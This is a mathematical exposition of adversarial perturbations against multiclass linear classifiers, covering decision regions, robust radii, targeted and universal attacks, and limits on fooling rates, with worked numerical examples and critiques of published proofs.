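Class 1's weight vector, w₁ = (1, 1), lies outside class 1's wedge. As an input, it has scores of 2, 3 and −5 for classes 1, 2 and 3, so it gets label 2. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0, on which class 1 scores zero, lies entirely in the regions of classes 2 and 3 except at the origin, so it is not a boundary of class 1's region.

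The normal w_i − w_j is close to one of the two weight vectors only when that vector is much longer than the other. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an extreme example where the label is the position of the first positive coordinate, or K if there is none. A linear machine approximates this rule if each class k has a score that depends only on coordinate k and a weight vector M times as long as that of class k + 1, for a very large M. The boundary between class i and any later class is then almost exactly x_i = 0. Class 1 receives nearly half of all Gaussian inputs, class 2 a quarter, class 3 an eighth, and so on. Weight vectors with such different lengths are hard to learn. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the multiclass perceptron, a simple method that corrects the weights after each mistake, can need more than polynomially many examples on this problem, even when every training label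 is correct.

### Shifting all the weight vectors

A single weight vector gives little information about its class's region, because adding the same vector v to all K weight vectors leaves every difference w_i − w_j unchanged. With v = (−1, −1), the three vectors of the example become (0, 0), (2, −1) and (−5, −2). Class 1 now scores zero for every input, but the boundaries and labels do not change.

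Among these equivalent machines, Crammer–Singer training produces the one whose weight vectors sum to zero, because those vectors have the smallest total squared length, as Doğan and colleagues showed. In the example, the total is 2 + 9 + 17 = 28 before the shift and 0 + 5 + 29 = 34 after it. Adding the same constant to all the numbers b_k also does not change the labels, but the usual penalty does not include these numbers, so training does not determine their sum.

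### Which classes win far from the origin?

At a distance t from the origin in the direction of a unit vector u, class k's score is t(w_k·u) + b_k. Once t is large enough, the differences between the b_k no longer matter, and the class with the largest w_k·u has the highest score. A class has the strictly largest w_k·u for some direction u exactly when its weight vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the weight vectors.

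The example's three weight vectors are the corners of a triangle. Each visible ray is perpendicular to one side of this triangle, and the angle of each region is 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle at the corresponding corner. The triangle's angle is about 14 degrees at w₃, so class 3 has a wide region, and about 132 degrees at w₁, so class 1 has a narrow one.

If w_k is not a corner of the hull, it is a weighted average of the other weight vectors. Without the numbers b_k, its score is then the same weighted average of the other scores, so no input gives class k the single highest score. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved a version of this in *Stolen Probability* for language models, which score every word in a vocabulary as a possible next word. They trained models on a small text collection and used an approximate method to look for words with weight vectors inside the hull. In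 one type of model, with vectors of 50 coordinates, the method flagged 6,155 words. The 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding unflagged words.

The problem arises only when there are many classes and few features, and even then it seems to be rare in larger models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public language and translation models with an exact test that includes the numbers b_k. Thirteen of them, all translation models, had vocabulary items that could never win, and most of those items were rare or noisy.

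### A region with no way out to infinity

The numbers b_k can give a class a region even if its weight vector lies inside the hull. Add a fourth class to the example, with w₄ = (0, 0) and b₄ = 1. It scores 1 for every input and wins where the other three scores are all below 1:

x₁ + x₂ < 1, 3x₁ < 1, −4x₁ − x₂ < 1.

These conditions describe a triangle with corners at (1/3, 2/3), (−2/3, 5/3) and (1/3, −7/3). Each of the three visible rays now starts at one of these corners instead of at the origin. The other classes keep their wedges with the tips cut off. At (100, 0), the scores are 100, 300, −400 and 1, so class 2 wins as before. Raising b₄ to 2 doubles the triangle's width and height. At b₄ = 0 the triangle shrinks to a single point. When b₄ is negative, the fourth class never wins, because the other three scores sum to zero and so cannot all be negative.

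The numbers b_k can decide the label even though, as Demeter and colleagues argue, they can change the probabilities only by a constant factor. At the origin, the fourth class scores 1 and the others score 0, so softmax gives the fourth class e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of each of the others, and the origin gets the fourth label.

*On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) studies maxout units, which are parts of a neural network that output the largest of several linear functions. They therefore divide up their inputs exactly as the highest-score rule does. In general, the regions can be found by plotting each class k as a point above w_k at height b_k and taking the convex hull of these points. A class has a region if its point is a corner of the hull that *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks* (2021) calls "visible from above". The region is bounded if,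 in addition, w_k lies strictly inside the hull of the weight vectors. In the example, the fourth class's point is a corner above the triangle formed by the other three, so its region is bounded.

A class whose weight vector lies on the edge of the hull, but not at a corner, can have an infinite strip as its region. In one dimension, the scores −x − 1, 0 and x − 1 give the middle class the interval from −1 to 1. Adding a second feature that all three classes ignore turns this interval into a strip that extends infinitely in the second direction.

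In a ten-class machine for 784-pixel images, only the limits on pixel values bound the regions. A bounded region in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 flat sides. With K classes, a region has at most K − 1 sides, one for each rival, so K must be at least d + 2. The minimum is three classes on a line, four in the plane and 786 for these images. With ten classes, the perturbations that leave every difference between class scores unchanged form a space of at least 775 dimensions.

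Grivas and colleagues' analysis implies that, with so many more features than classes, all 3,628,800 rankings of ten classes occur somewhere unless the weight vectors are specially arranged. Every pair of classes then shares a visible boundary, but that boundary may lie outside the range of valid images. Grivas and colleagues remark that limiting the inputs removes no region from a machine without the numbers b_k, as long as the allowed range includes the origin. This holds only if the origin is inside the range and not on its edge, and pixel values from 0 to 1 put it at a corner. In the three-class example, if neither feature can be negative, class 3's score is never above zero and class 1's is never below it, so class 3 never wins outright, even though its region is the widest of the three when the features are unrestricted.

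## Which inputs can be relabelled, and to which class?

An attacker who only needs to change the label can move the input across any side of its region. This problem has an exact formula, much like the one for two classes. To get a particular label, the attacker has to move the input into that label's region, which may not touch the region where the input starts. This problem has no such formula in general, but standard solvers can handle it.

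### The nearest boundary

Let y be the label of x, and let L_k be its score lead over a rival k:

L_k = (w_y − w_k)·x + (b_y − b_k).

Let D_k denote the dual norm of w_y − w_k. A perturbation r changes the lead over rival k by (w_y − w_k)·r, which is at most D_k ||r|| in absolute value, so the new lead is at least L_k − D_k ||r||. If ||r|| is less than L_k / D_k for every rival k, all K − 1 leads stay positive and the label does not change.

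Now let k be the rival with the smallest ratio. Some perturbation of size L_k / D_k brings the lead over k down to exactly zero, and a slightly longer one in the same direction makes it negative. Class y then no longer has the highest score. Hence

robust radius of x = the smallest value of L_k / D_k over all rivals k.

The proof also gives the new label. If every other rival has a larger ratio, class y is still ahead of all of them when it ties with k. Classes y and k therefore share the highest score at that point, and a small overshoot produces the label k. For ℓ2 perturbations, the attacker moves x straight towards this boundary:

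r = −L_k (w_y − w_k) / ||w_y − w_k||₂².

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived this result for linear scores as the first step of DeepFool. They describe the radius as the distance from x to the set of points outside its region. They also give the rule for other norms, including ℓ∞, for which the attacker shifts every coordinate by L_k / D_k in whichever direction favours class k. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same ℓ∞ distance.

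The three-class machine with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (3, 0) and w₃ = (−4, −1) gives the input x = (1, −2) scores of −1, 3 and −2, so it assigns label 2. Class 1 scores 4 points lower than class 2, and class 3 scores 5 points lower.

| Size of r measured in | Distance to the boundary with class 1 | Distance to the boundary with class 3 | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 4/√5 ≈ 1.789 | 5/√50 ≈ 0.707 | (−0.7, −0.1) |
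| ℓ∞ | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 5/8 = 0.625 | (−0.625, −0.625) |
| ℓ1 | 4/2 = 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | (−0.714, 0) |

Class 3 is the nearest rival in all three rows, even though it has the lowest score. The vector w₂ − w₃ = (7, 1) is more than three times as long as w₂ − w₁ = (2, −1), so a perturbation of a given size can reduce class 2's lead over class 3 by much more than its lead over class 1. The scores alone therefore don't determine which label an input will take when an attacker perturbs it.

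An attacker who wrongly aims at the runner-up, class 1, still changes the label here. On the straight path towards the boundary with class 1, the input enters the region of class 3 after a distance of 0.860, about 22% more than necessary.

The nearest rival class can also depend on the norm. The input (4, −1) has scores 3, 12 and −15, so it is assigned to class 2. Class 3 is nearer in the ℓ2 norm (3.82, against 4.02 for class 1), but class 1 is nearer in the ℓ∞ norm (3, against 3.375 for class 3). An attacker making the smallest change that alters the label would therefore move this input to class 3 if the change is measured by its Euclidean length, or to class 1 if it is measured by the largest shift in any feature.

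Su and colleagues prove the ℓ2 formula for Crammer–Singer machines without the numbers b_k and use angles to find the nearest rival. In such a machine, the lead over class k is (w_y − w_k)·x, so the distance to the boundary with class k is ||x||₂ times the cosine of the angle between x and w_y − w_k. The nearest rival is the class with the largest angle. For x = (1, −2), the angle is about 37 degrees for class 1 and 72 degrees for class 3, so class 3 is the nearest rival. Doubling every feature of an input leaves the angles unchanged and doubles the robust radius, so in these machines a brighter copy of an image is harder to relabel with a perturbation of fixed size.

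### Which inputs are safe?

Inside a region, each ratio L_k / D_k is a linear function of x plus a constant, and the robust radius is the smallest of these ratios. The midpoint of two inputs with the same label therefore has a robust radius at least as large as the average of their two radii. For example, blending two images that the machine labels "4" never produces an image that is easier to relabel than both of them.

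The inputs that no perturbation of size ε can relabel form a smaller polyhedron inside the region, with every side moved inwards by ε. A bounded region therefore limits the robust radius of the inputs in it. Adding a fourth class with w₄ = (0, 0) and b₄ = 1 to the example gives that class a triangular region, and the largest circle that fits inside it has a radius of about 0.35. An ℓ2 perturbation slightly longer than that can relabel any input of the fourth class. The other three regions extend to infinity and contain inputs with arbitrarily large robust radii.

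The two-class guarantee carries over to many classes. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* states that if the score of class y exceeds that of every other class k by more than ε D_k, no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbation of size up to ε can change the label. As with two classes, no weaker condition guarantees this.

Checking the condition takes little computation. A machine with ten classes has 45 differences between weight vectors, and their dual norms need to be computed only once. Each new input then requires ten scores and nine divisions. The paper proposes reporting the share of test inputs that have a certificate at each perturbation size ε, so that readers can compare two machines without running any attack.

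The classifiers in that paper first compress the input with a matrix and then apply a linear machine to the compressed features. Its theoretical argument is that a matrix with many zeros lowers the dual norms and so enlarges the certified radii. This argument is incomplete because each radius is the ratio of a lead to a dual norm. Halving all the weights halves both, so the radii don't change. Zeros in the matrix enlarge the radii only if they reduce the norms by a larger factor than the leads.

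### Limits on feature values

The formula assumes that the attacker can move x anywhere, but a black pixel cannot become darker and a word cannot appear a negative number of times. Such limits cannot make the attack easier, so a certificate computed without them remains valid, although the robust radius may be larger than the formula gives.

Suppose both features in the example must stay between −2 and 2. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation takes (1, −2) to (0.3, −2.1), which is outside the limits. Clipping the second feature back to −2 gives (0.3, −2), where class 2 scores 0.9 and class 3 scores 0.8, so the label does not change. The closest point on the decision boundary within the limits is (0.286, −2), at a distance of 0.714 from (1, −2).

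Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that DeepFool clips in this way, while their attack on neural networks finds the exact point. They cite a 2017 proof by Hein and Andriushchenko that, for all three norms, finding this point takes about as long as sorting the d features. The same computation detects when no point on the boundary lies within the limits, in which case Croce and Hein's attack moves the input to the corner of the allowed range closest to the boundary.

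For a linear machine, one can repeat the exact computation for each of the K − 1 rival classes and keep the shortest perturbation. Limits on the features can change which rival gives the shortest one. In the example, class 3 is out of reach if the first feature must be at least 0.5 and the second must still stay between −2 and 2. Reaching class 3 would then require a second feature of −3.5 or less. The closest point with another label is now next to (0.5, 1), where classes 1 and 2 tie. The robust radius rises from 0.707 to 3.04, and the new label is 1 instead of 3.

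### Reaching a chosen class

Suppose the attacker wants (1, −2) to get label 1. The pairwise formula moves it by (−1.6, 0.8) to (−0.6, −1.2), where classes 1 and 2 tie at −1.8. Class 3 scores 3.6 there, so the perturbed input is deep inside class 3's region. The perturbation also lowered class 1's score, from −1 to −1.8, and closed the gap with class 2 only because class 2's score fell more.

To produce the label t, the attacker has to put class t ahead of every other class at once:

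minimise ||r|| subject to (w_t − w_k)·(x + r) + (b_t − b_k) ≥ 0 for all k ≠ t.

These are the K − 1 conditions that define the region of class t, with ties allowed. The region is a polyhedron, and the solution projects x onto it by moving x to the nearest point. With the ℓ2 norm this is a quadratic program, and with ℓ1 or ℓ∞ it is a linear program. Limits on the features add at most 2d more linear conditions. If no part of the region lies within these limits, the problem has no solution and no allowed perturbation can produce that label.

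The pairwise formula gives only a lower bound for the targeted problem, because it uses just one of the K − 1 conditions. The bound is exact when the nearest point that satisfies this condition also satisfies the others. This is always true for the nearest rival, as shown in the proof for untargeted perturbations, but it can fail for a rival farther away.

In the example, the region of class 1 is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the tip is the wedge's closest point to (1, −2).

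| Size of r measured in | Lower bound for label 1 | Actual minimum for label 1 | Minimum for any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.789 | 2.236 | 0.707 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.333 | 2 | 0.625 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 3 | 0.714 |

The perturbation in all three cases is (−1, 2). All classes tie at the origin, so the attacker must go past it into the wedge. For instance, the scores at (0, 0.1) are 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

This perturbation mixes two directions:

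(−1, 2) = 4/3 (w₁ − w₂) + 1/3 (w₁ − w₃).

The first part makes the scores of class 1 and class 2 equal. The second keeps class 3's score from exceeding theirs, even though class 3 initially scored lower than class 1. In general, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation without feature limits is a combination of the directions w_t − w_k with nonnegative coefficients. Only classes that tie with t after the perturbation can have positive coefficients, and these can include classes that initially scored lower than t.

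The untargeted problem is easier than the targeted one, even though the inputs outside a region usually form a non-convex set and those inside the target region form a convex one. The outside is a union of half-spaces, so the attacker can compute the distance to each half-space separately and take the smallest. To reach the target region, which is an intersection of half-spaces, an input must satisfy all the conditions at once.

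Attacks on neural networks use the same conditions, but with curved boundaries. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) sets one condition per competing class for a targeted attack and enforces the feature limits during the search instead of clipping afterwards. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) searches for small perturbations, targeted or untargeted, by raising the size limit while the attack fails and lowering it once the attack succeeds.

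### How many features must the attacker change?

In 2012, before most of the work on adversarial perturbations of neural networks, Xiao and colleagues studied how much an input must change to reach each class. Their example is a pharmaceutical advertiser who wants a spam filter to file a message under another topic, and would prefer lifestyle to politics because lifestyle readers are more likely to buy. Each target class therefore has its own minimum change. They measure the change by a weighted ℓ1 distance, which can count a unit change to one feature more heavily than a unit change to another.

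When changes to all features are weighted equally, the smallest total change that gives an input a different label is a change to a single feature, as with two classes. In the example, lowering the first feature of (1, −2) by 0.714 is enough to change its label to class 3.

The result does not hold for every target class. To get label 1 by changing one feature, the attacker has to raise the second feature from −2 to 2, a perturbation of size 4. If the attacker changes both features, a perturbation of size 3 is enough.

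Their theorem also requires the region of the current label to lie strictly inside the feature limits. Only a bounded region can do this, and text classifiers have too few classes to form bounded regions. The conclusion may still hold, because it only requires enough room to change the one best feature.

Xiao and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker, who sees only the machine's labels. Their search changes one feature at a time, looks for points where the label changes, and keeps the least-altered input found so far for each class as a new starting point. They limited the search to 10,000 queries and compared its results with the true minimum changes, which they computed from the weights by solving the targeted problem.

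The first test used 7,505 documents from 20 internet newsgroups, each represented by its counts of 61,188 words. The attacker had to disguise a message from the group for sale notices as a message from each of the other 19 groups. On average, the disguises changed the message 79% more than the minimum needed (an error of 0.79). Part of this excess may be unavoidable, because the search changed only whole words, while the minimum was calculated with fractions of a word allowed.

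The second test used 210 photographs of ten Japanese women with different facial expressions, and the attacker had to get one woman's face classified as each of the other nine. The average error was 0.51. Xiao and colleagues judged that many of the disguised faces still resembled the original woman. However, the attack altered 100 summary features of each image (principal components) and limited those features, not the pixels, so a disguised face could have invalid pixel values.

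Labelling all their training data correctly did not protect either machine from adversarial perturbations. The errors of 0.79 and 0.51 measure how well the search worked rather than how vulnerable the machines are. An attacker who knows the weights can avoid these errors by solving the targeted problem directly.

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) asked how many features an attacker must change to reach any chosen class, if each feature can change by any amount. They argue that a neural network with K classes should need about K changes. The idea is easiest to see in a linear machine, where the attacker has to control the K − 1 differences between the target's score and the other scores. Changing K − 1 features alters these differences through a square matrix of weight differences. If the matrix is invertible, the attacker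 can give the differences any values. A linear machine for ten digits would then need at most nine changed pixels, if pixel values had no limits.

The networks in the paper are made of linear pieces, and the proposed attack applies this argument one piece at a time. The attacker starts from an image x and picks another image that already has the desired label. Moving in a straight line from x to that image would change the network's K outputs along some path. The attacker makes the outputs follow the same path by changing only K chosen pixels of x. The same K pixels are reused in every piece, so crossing more pieces does not in itself require more pixels. At the border between two pieces, the change needed to follow the path can push the input back into the piece it just left, but changing one extra pixel usually prevents this.

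Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a small network with one hidden layer that classified 95.72% of handwritten test digits correctly. They allowed changes only to the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images. Different changes to these pixels could make the network label a "7" as any of the other nine digits, and could match all ten outputs of an image of the target digit. The attack found no way to do this with 10 pixels. These results come from only one network, and many of the randomised runs failed before one succeeded.

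They also considered a different kind of linear classifier, which labels inputs by their side of each of several hyperplanes. Twenty hyperplanes can define more than a million cells, one for each combination of sides. With random weights and 250 features, changing two features could reach about 35% of these cells, and the share rose quickly towards 100% as the number of features increased. They note that a machine with the highest-score rule does not work this way, so the figure of two changes does not carry over to it.

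The main weakness of the argument is that it limits the number of changed pixels but not their values. The resulting image may need pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and it may be far from the original in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Shamir and colleagues left open whether a similar argument works for ℓ2 distance, and how many more pixels the attacker needs to change when pixel values are limited.

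Later work examined the small size of perturbations rather than the number of changed pixels. Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first pulls a network's boundary close to the thin set of realistic images, then bends it into shallow dimples around the training examples. A short step off that set would then cross the boundary. This explanation does not apply to a linear machine, because its flat boundaries cannot form dimples.

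### Perturbations larger than the minimum

An input that has barely crossed a boundary has almost equal scores for two classes. An attacker who is allowed a larger perturbation can give the wrong class a large lead in score. For a linear machine with a size limit of ε and no feature limits, the best target is the rival class k with the smallest L_k − ε D_k.

The class that the attacker can put furthest ahead need not be the nearest rival. For the input (4, −1) and ℓ∞ perturbations, class 1 is the nearest, at a distance of 3. With ε = 4, however, the attacker can put class 1 ahead of class 2 by only 3 points, but class 3 ahead of class 2 by 5.

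In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) built untargeted and targeted attacks against the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects shown to it by a human teacher. A pretrained neural network turns each photograph into 4,096 features, and a one-versus-rest support vector machine, which can be retrained quickly when the teacher introduces a new object, assigns the label. The untargeted attack lowers the true class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes, while the targeted attack raises a chosen class's score relative to the highest of the rest. Both attacks change the image in small steps and keep it within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original.

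The attacker can also keep a pixel unchanged by setting its lower and upper limits to its current value. Melis and colleagues used this to confine a perturbation to the label on a bottle of laundry detergent, and the machine then classified the bottle as a cup. An attacker could in principle print the altered label as a sticker, but Melis and colleagues did not test a physical one.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) showed that following the strongest rival class can fail even when the scores are linear. The paper studied untargeted attacks that start at a random point within the size limit and repeatedly step in the direction that most improves the strongest rival's position. Suppose an input on a line has one rival to its left, just within reach, and another to its right, just out of reach. If an attack starts too far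 to the right, the right-hand rival is the strongest there, so the attack moves right until it hits the limit and misses the successful perturbation on the left.

Gowal and colleagues repeated this situation a million times with three classes and random weights. When a successful perturbation existed, two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The rate fell to 92.39% when the input could be relabelled to only one of the two rival classes. Targeting each rival in turn succeeded every time, and they prove that it always does for linear scores when the allowed inputs form a convex set. The exact robust radius comes from the same separation into K − 1 simple problems. An evaluation that misses successful perturbations, as the random starts sometimes did, makes a machine look more robust than it is.

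Melis and colleagues also proposed defending the robot by having it refuse to label unfamiliar inputs. It rejects an input if the highest score is not positive, which means that none of the K two-class machines accepts it, and can then ask its teacher for help. The rule needs scores that fall as an input moves away from the training data, so they used a Gaussian kernel. It would not work for a Crammer–Singer machine without the numbers b_k, because that machine's scores sum to zero, so the highest is positive unless all are zero.

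The tests of the defence used two sets of photographs, one with 28 objects and one with 7. As the allowed perturbation grew, the linear machine and the ordinary kernel machine lost accuracy at about the same rate. The machine with rejection lost accuracy more slowly in most tests. Its accuracy rose under small perturbations, probably because these moved images into parts of the feature space far from any training data, where the machine could reject them. A stricter threshold, which made each two-class machine reject a further 5% of its own class's images, gave more protection but caused more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

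Larger perturbations still defeated the defence by moving images among the training examples of another class, where the scores are positive again. The attack's objective compared scores only with one another, not with the rejection threshold. An attacker who knew the rule could also require the wrong class's score to be positive, and would probably do better than these results suggest.

Much of the weakness lay in the neural network that supplied the features. Melis and colleagues changed images by an ℓ2 distance of 10 and measured how far the 4,096 features moved. Random changes moved them by 0.022 on average, while adversarial changes of the same size moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. Even if the multiclass machine has a large robust radius in feature space, a small change to the photograph can therefore move the features beyond it.

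## How many classes can one perturbation fool?

In a linear machine, a universal perturbation r changes the score of class k by the same amount, w_k·r, for every input. We call this amount the gain of class k, and it can be negative. The K gains do not depend on the numbers b_k, and they determine which labels r can change.

### The favoured class keeps its inputs

The favoured class f is the one with the largest gain. Take any input x with label f, so that s_f > s_k for every other class k. After the attack,

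s_f + w_f·r > s_k + w_k·r,

because s_f is larger than s_k and w_f·r is at least as large as w_k·r. The input keeps its label. This holds for every input of class f, and for r of any size. If all K classes have inputs, one perturbation can therefore fool at most K − 1 of them. With K = 2 that leaves one class, as in the two-class proof.

The same inequality limits which labels the fooled inputs can receive. If r changes an input's label from q to k, the score for k must have gained more than the score for q, because q scored higher before the attack. Labels therefore change only to classes with larger gains, so no universal perturbation can turn some 4s into 9s and also some 9s into 4s. The class with the second-largest gain can lose inputs only to the favoured class.

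If several classes tie for the largest gain, inputs assigned to any of them keep their labels, so a perturbation that produces a two-way tie can fool at most K − 2 classes.

The attacker can reach K − 1 if one class gains strictly more than all the others. Multiplying r by a number t multiplies every gain by t, so class f catches up with class k on input x when

t · (w_f − w_k)·r = s_k − s_f.

For a finite data set, one of these values of t is the largest, and any t above it gives every input the label f. If new inputs can have arbitrarily large leads, no single t is enough for all of them, but the share of inputs not labelled f shrinks towards zero as t grows.

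A perturbation can raise one class's score more than every other class's only if that class's weight vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the weight vectors. The same restriction applies to the classes that can have the highest score far from the origin.

### The ceiling on the fooling rate

Let θ_k be the share of inputs that the machine assigns to class k before the attack. The favoured class keeps all of its inputs, so

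fooling rate ≤ 1 − θ_f ≤ 1 − (smallest θ_k).

For balanced classes the ceiling is 1 − 1/K, which gives 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for 1,000. Unbalanced classes have a higher ceiling because the smallest share is below 1/K. Shares are counted from the predicted labels, not the true ones. If a digit reader is given equal numbers of each digit but labels only 6% of the images "5", its ceiling is 94%.

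When a perturbation reaches the maximum fooling rate of 90% on a ten-class machine, the machine gives every image the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of images that belong to that class, about 10%, which is no better than guessing. The machine is therefore useless, even though the perturbation leaves 10% of the labels unchanged.

With 1,000 classes, the ceiling hardly constrains the attacker. In the 2016 paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels of up to 93.7% of 50,000 photographs by adding one faint pattern. Their classifiers were neural networks, so the linear proof does not apply, but the new labels were concentrated in a similar way. For one network, the researchers drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received, and the arrows mostly led to a few "dominant" labels. They guessed that these labels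 occupy large regions of the image space. In a linear machine, the gains determine which label dominates under a strong perturbation, and the class with the largest gain need not have the widest region.

### When the ceiling is higher or lower

The count of K − 1 depends on every class having inputs. If the favoured class has none, a large enough perturbation can relabel every input. The favoured class can easily be empty when the attacker collects images of only a few classes, or when the machine never predicts a rare class. Su and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every class has a positive share of the inputs.

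The ceiling can also be too high. A class with a bounded region has its weight vector strictly inside the convex hull of the others, so in every direction some other class gains more, and the bounded class is never the favoured one. For example, a fourth class with w₄ = (0, 0) and b₄ = 1, added to the three-class example, always has a gain of zero. The other three gains sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive. The fourth class wins in a triangle whose longest side is √17 ≈ 4.12, so any longer perturbation moves every input of the class out of the triangle.

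Suppose the fourth class has 1% of the inputs and the other three have 33% each. The general formula gives a ceiling of 99%, but the attacker must favour one of the three large classes, so the perturbation can fool at most 67% of the inputs. For a machine with distinct weight vectors, the exact ceiling is 1 minus the smallest share among the classes at the corners of the hull.

Limits on the size of r reduce the fooling rate further. A perturbation of size ε can relabel only inputs with a robust radius of at most ε, and most of those usually keep their labels because r points in the right direction for only some of them.

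The proof also holds only if every input receives exactly the same change. Many attacks break this condition because they clip the perturbed features to their allowed range. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025), for example, defines a single vector for all images of one class but projects each perturbed image onto the set of valid images. Clipping cancels different parts of r for different inputs, so the perturbation can then fool the favoured class too.

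A two-class example is enough to show this. Suppose all three features lie between 0 and 1, the score is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, and r = (1, 1, 0).

| Input | Score | After adding r and clipping | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 |

Without clipping, r changes no score, because w·r = 1 − 1 = 0. Clipping removes the increase in x₁ from the first input and the increase in x₂ from the second, so r fools both classes. The theorem and its upper limits therefore apply to perturbations added without clipping. In images with large black areas, clipping removes every change that would darken those areas, so it may matter in practice.

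Some data have stricter constraints than images do. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) argues that many earlier attacks work mainly in domains such as images, where the features have no explicit constraints, and it builds constraints into the search for a perturbation. A result that requires a sufficiently large perturbation is of little use if the constraints forbid one that large.

### One vector for one class

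A class-universal perturbation only has to change the labels of the inputs of a single class q. For a finite data set, such a perturbation always exists if at least one other class l has a different weight vector from q. Each unit of movement along w_l − w_q reduces the lead of q over l by ||w_l − w_q||₂, so a large enough perturbation gives l a higher score than q on every input. No input then keeps label q, though some may be assigned to a third class whose score increases even more.

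The difficulty is to relabel as many inputs as possible with a vector of limited size ξ. Su and colleagues find the nearest rival of each input in class q, let l be the class that is nearest most often, and use

r = ξ (w_l − w_q) / ||w_l − w_q||₂.

Their 2022 abstract called this an explicit solution, as in the two-class case. In the journal version, *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Adversarial Perturbations against Support Vector Machines*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead call the multiclass solutions approximate for both class-universal and universal perturbations.

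The weaker claim is the right one. In the three-class machine with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (3, 0) and w₃ = (−4, −1), take two inputs of class 1, (0.9, 2) and (−0.7, 2). The first is close to the boundary with class 2 and the second is close to the boundary with class 3. Each rival is nearest for half of the class, so the formula allows either direction. With ξ = 0.3, either direction relabels only one of the two inputs. Moving straight down by 0.3 relabels both:

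| Input | Scores after moving down by 0.3 | New label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 2) | 2.6, 2.7, −5.3 | 2 |
| (−0.7, 2) | 1.0, −2.1, 1.1 | 3 |

The best direction here lies between the perpendiculars to the two rival classes' boundaries. The formula also ignores distances. If most inputs have the same nearest rival but are too far away to reach it, the attacker can fool more inputs by targeting a minority close to a different boundary. Neither problem arises with two classes, because all inputs of a class share one shortest direction.

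Gupta and colleagues also start from the fact that no single rival is best for a whole class, but they replace the rival with an average. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, they shift each feature by ε in the direction of the sign of

(average of the other weight vectors) − w_q.

The average rival's score rises relative to class q's, so at least one actual rival's score does too. Since the class is finite, a large enough ε relabels every input in it. This substitution makes the attack somewhat less efficient. When Gupta and colleagues used it in an attack on neural networks that was otherwise fitted to each image, the fooling rate fell by 3 to 16 percentage points.

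If the weight vectors sum to zero, this average direction is a positive multiple of −w_q. For class 1 in the example, it lowers both features equally. A shift of 0.3 lowers the score of class 1 by 0.6 and that of class 2 by 0.9, so class 1's score rises relative to class 2's. Of the two inputs above, the shift relabels only (−0.7, 2).

Gupta and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know an image's class could add the perturbation for one class to every image, so that the machine never predicts that class. This could, for instance, get indecent images past a filter. For a linear machine, the order of the gains determines whether the perturbation can instead move inputs into the class the attacker wants to suppress. If that class gains least, no input can move into it. In the numerical example, the attacker wants to suppress class 1, but class 2 gains even less. The input (1, 1.9)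 has label 2, and shifting both features down by 0.3 changes its label to 1.

### Does a class's own weight vector favour it?

For universal perturbations, Su and colleagues prove the ceiling of 1 minus the smallest predicted share. For each class q, they consider the set of perturbations r under which some other class gains more than q. No r belongs to all K sets, because some class always has the largest gain. The ceiling holds however the attacker constructs r.

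They also propose a specific perturbation for large ξ. The attacker picks the smallest class l, so as to sacrifice as few inputs as possible, and adds

r = ξ w_l / ||w_l||₂.

The direction w_l raises the score of class l fastest, but a rival's score may rise even faster in that direction, and the attacker needs class l to gain more than its rivals. Su and colleagues correctly observe that, in a machine without the numbers b_k, a perturbation favours class l exactly when the machine would assign label l to that perturbation as an input. They then state that w_l "must belong to" the region of perturbations that favour class l. This is false in the three-class example, where w₁ as an input scores 2 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, so a perturbation along w₁ favours class 2.

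Suppose the machine assigns 10% of inputs to class 1 and 45% to each of the other two classes. The ceiling on the fooling rate is 90%, and the formula selects class 1 as the class to favour. As ξ grows, every input ends up in class 2 instead. Inputs that were already in class 2 keep their label, so the fooling rate stops at 55%.

Crammer–Singer training produces exactly this machine when it omits the numbers b_k, sets C to at least 17, and uses four examples: (0, 1) in class 1, (2/9, −5/9) in class 2, and (−1/5, 0) and (−1/9, −2/9) in class 3. On each example, the correct class then scores at least 1 higher than every other class, and no other weights achieve this with a smaller total squared length. The counterexample is therefore within the setting of the theorem.

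A perturbation along w_l does favour class l whenever

w_l·w_l > w_l·w_q for every other class q.

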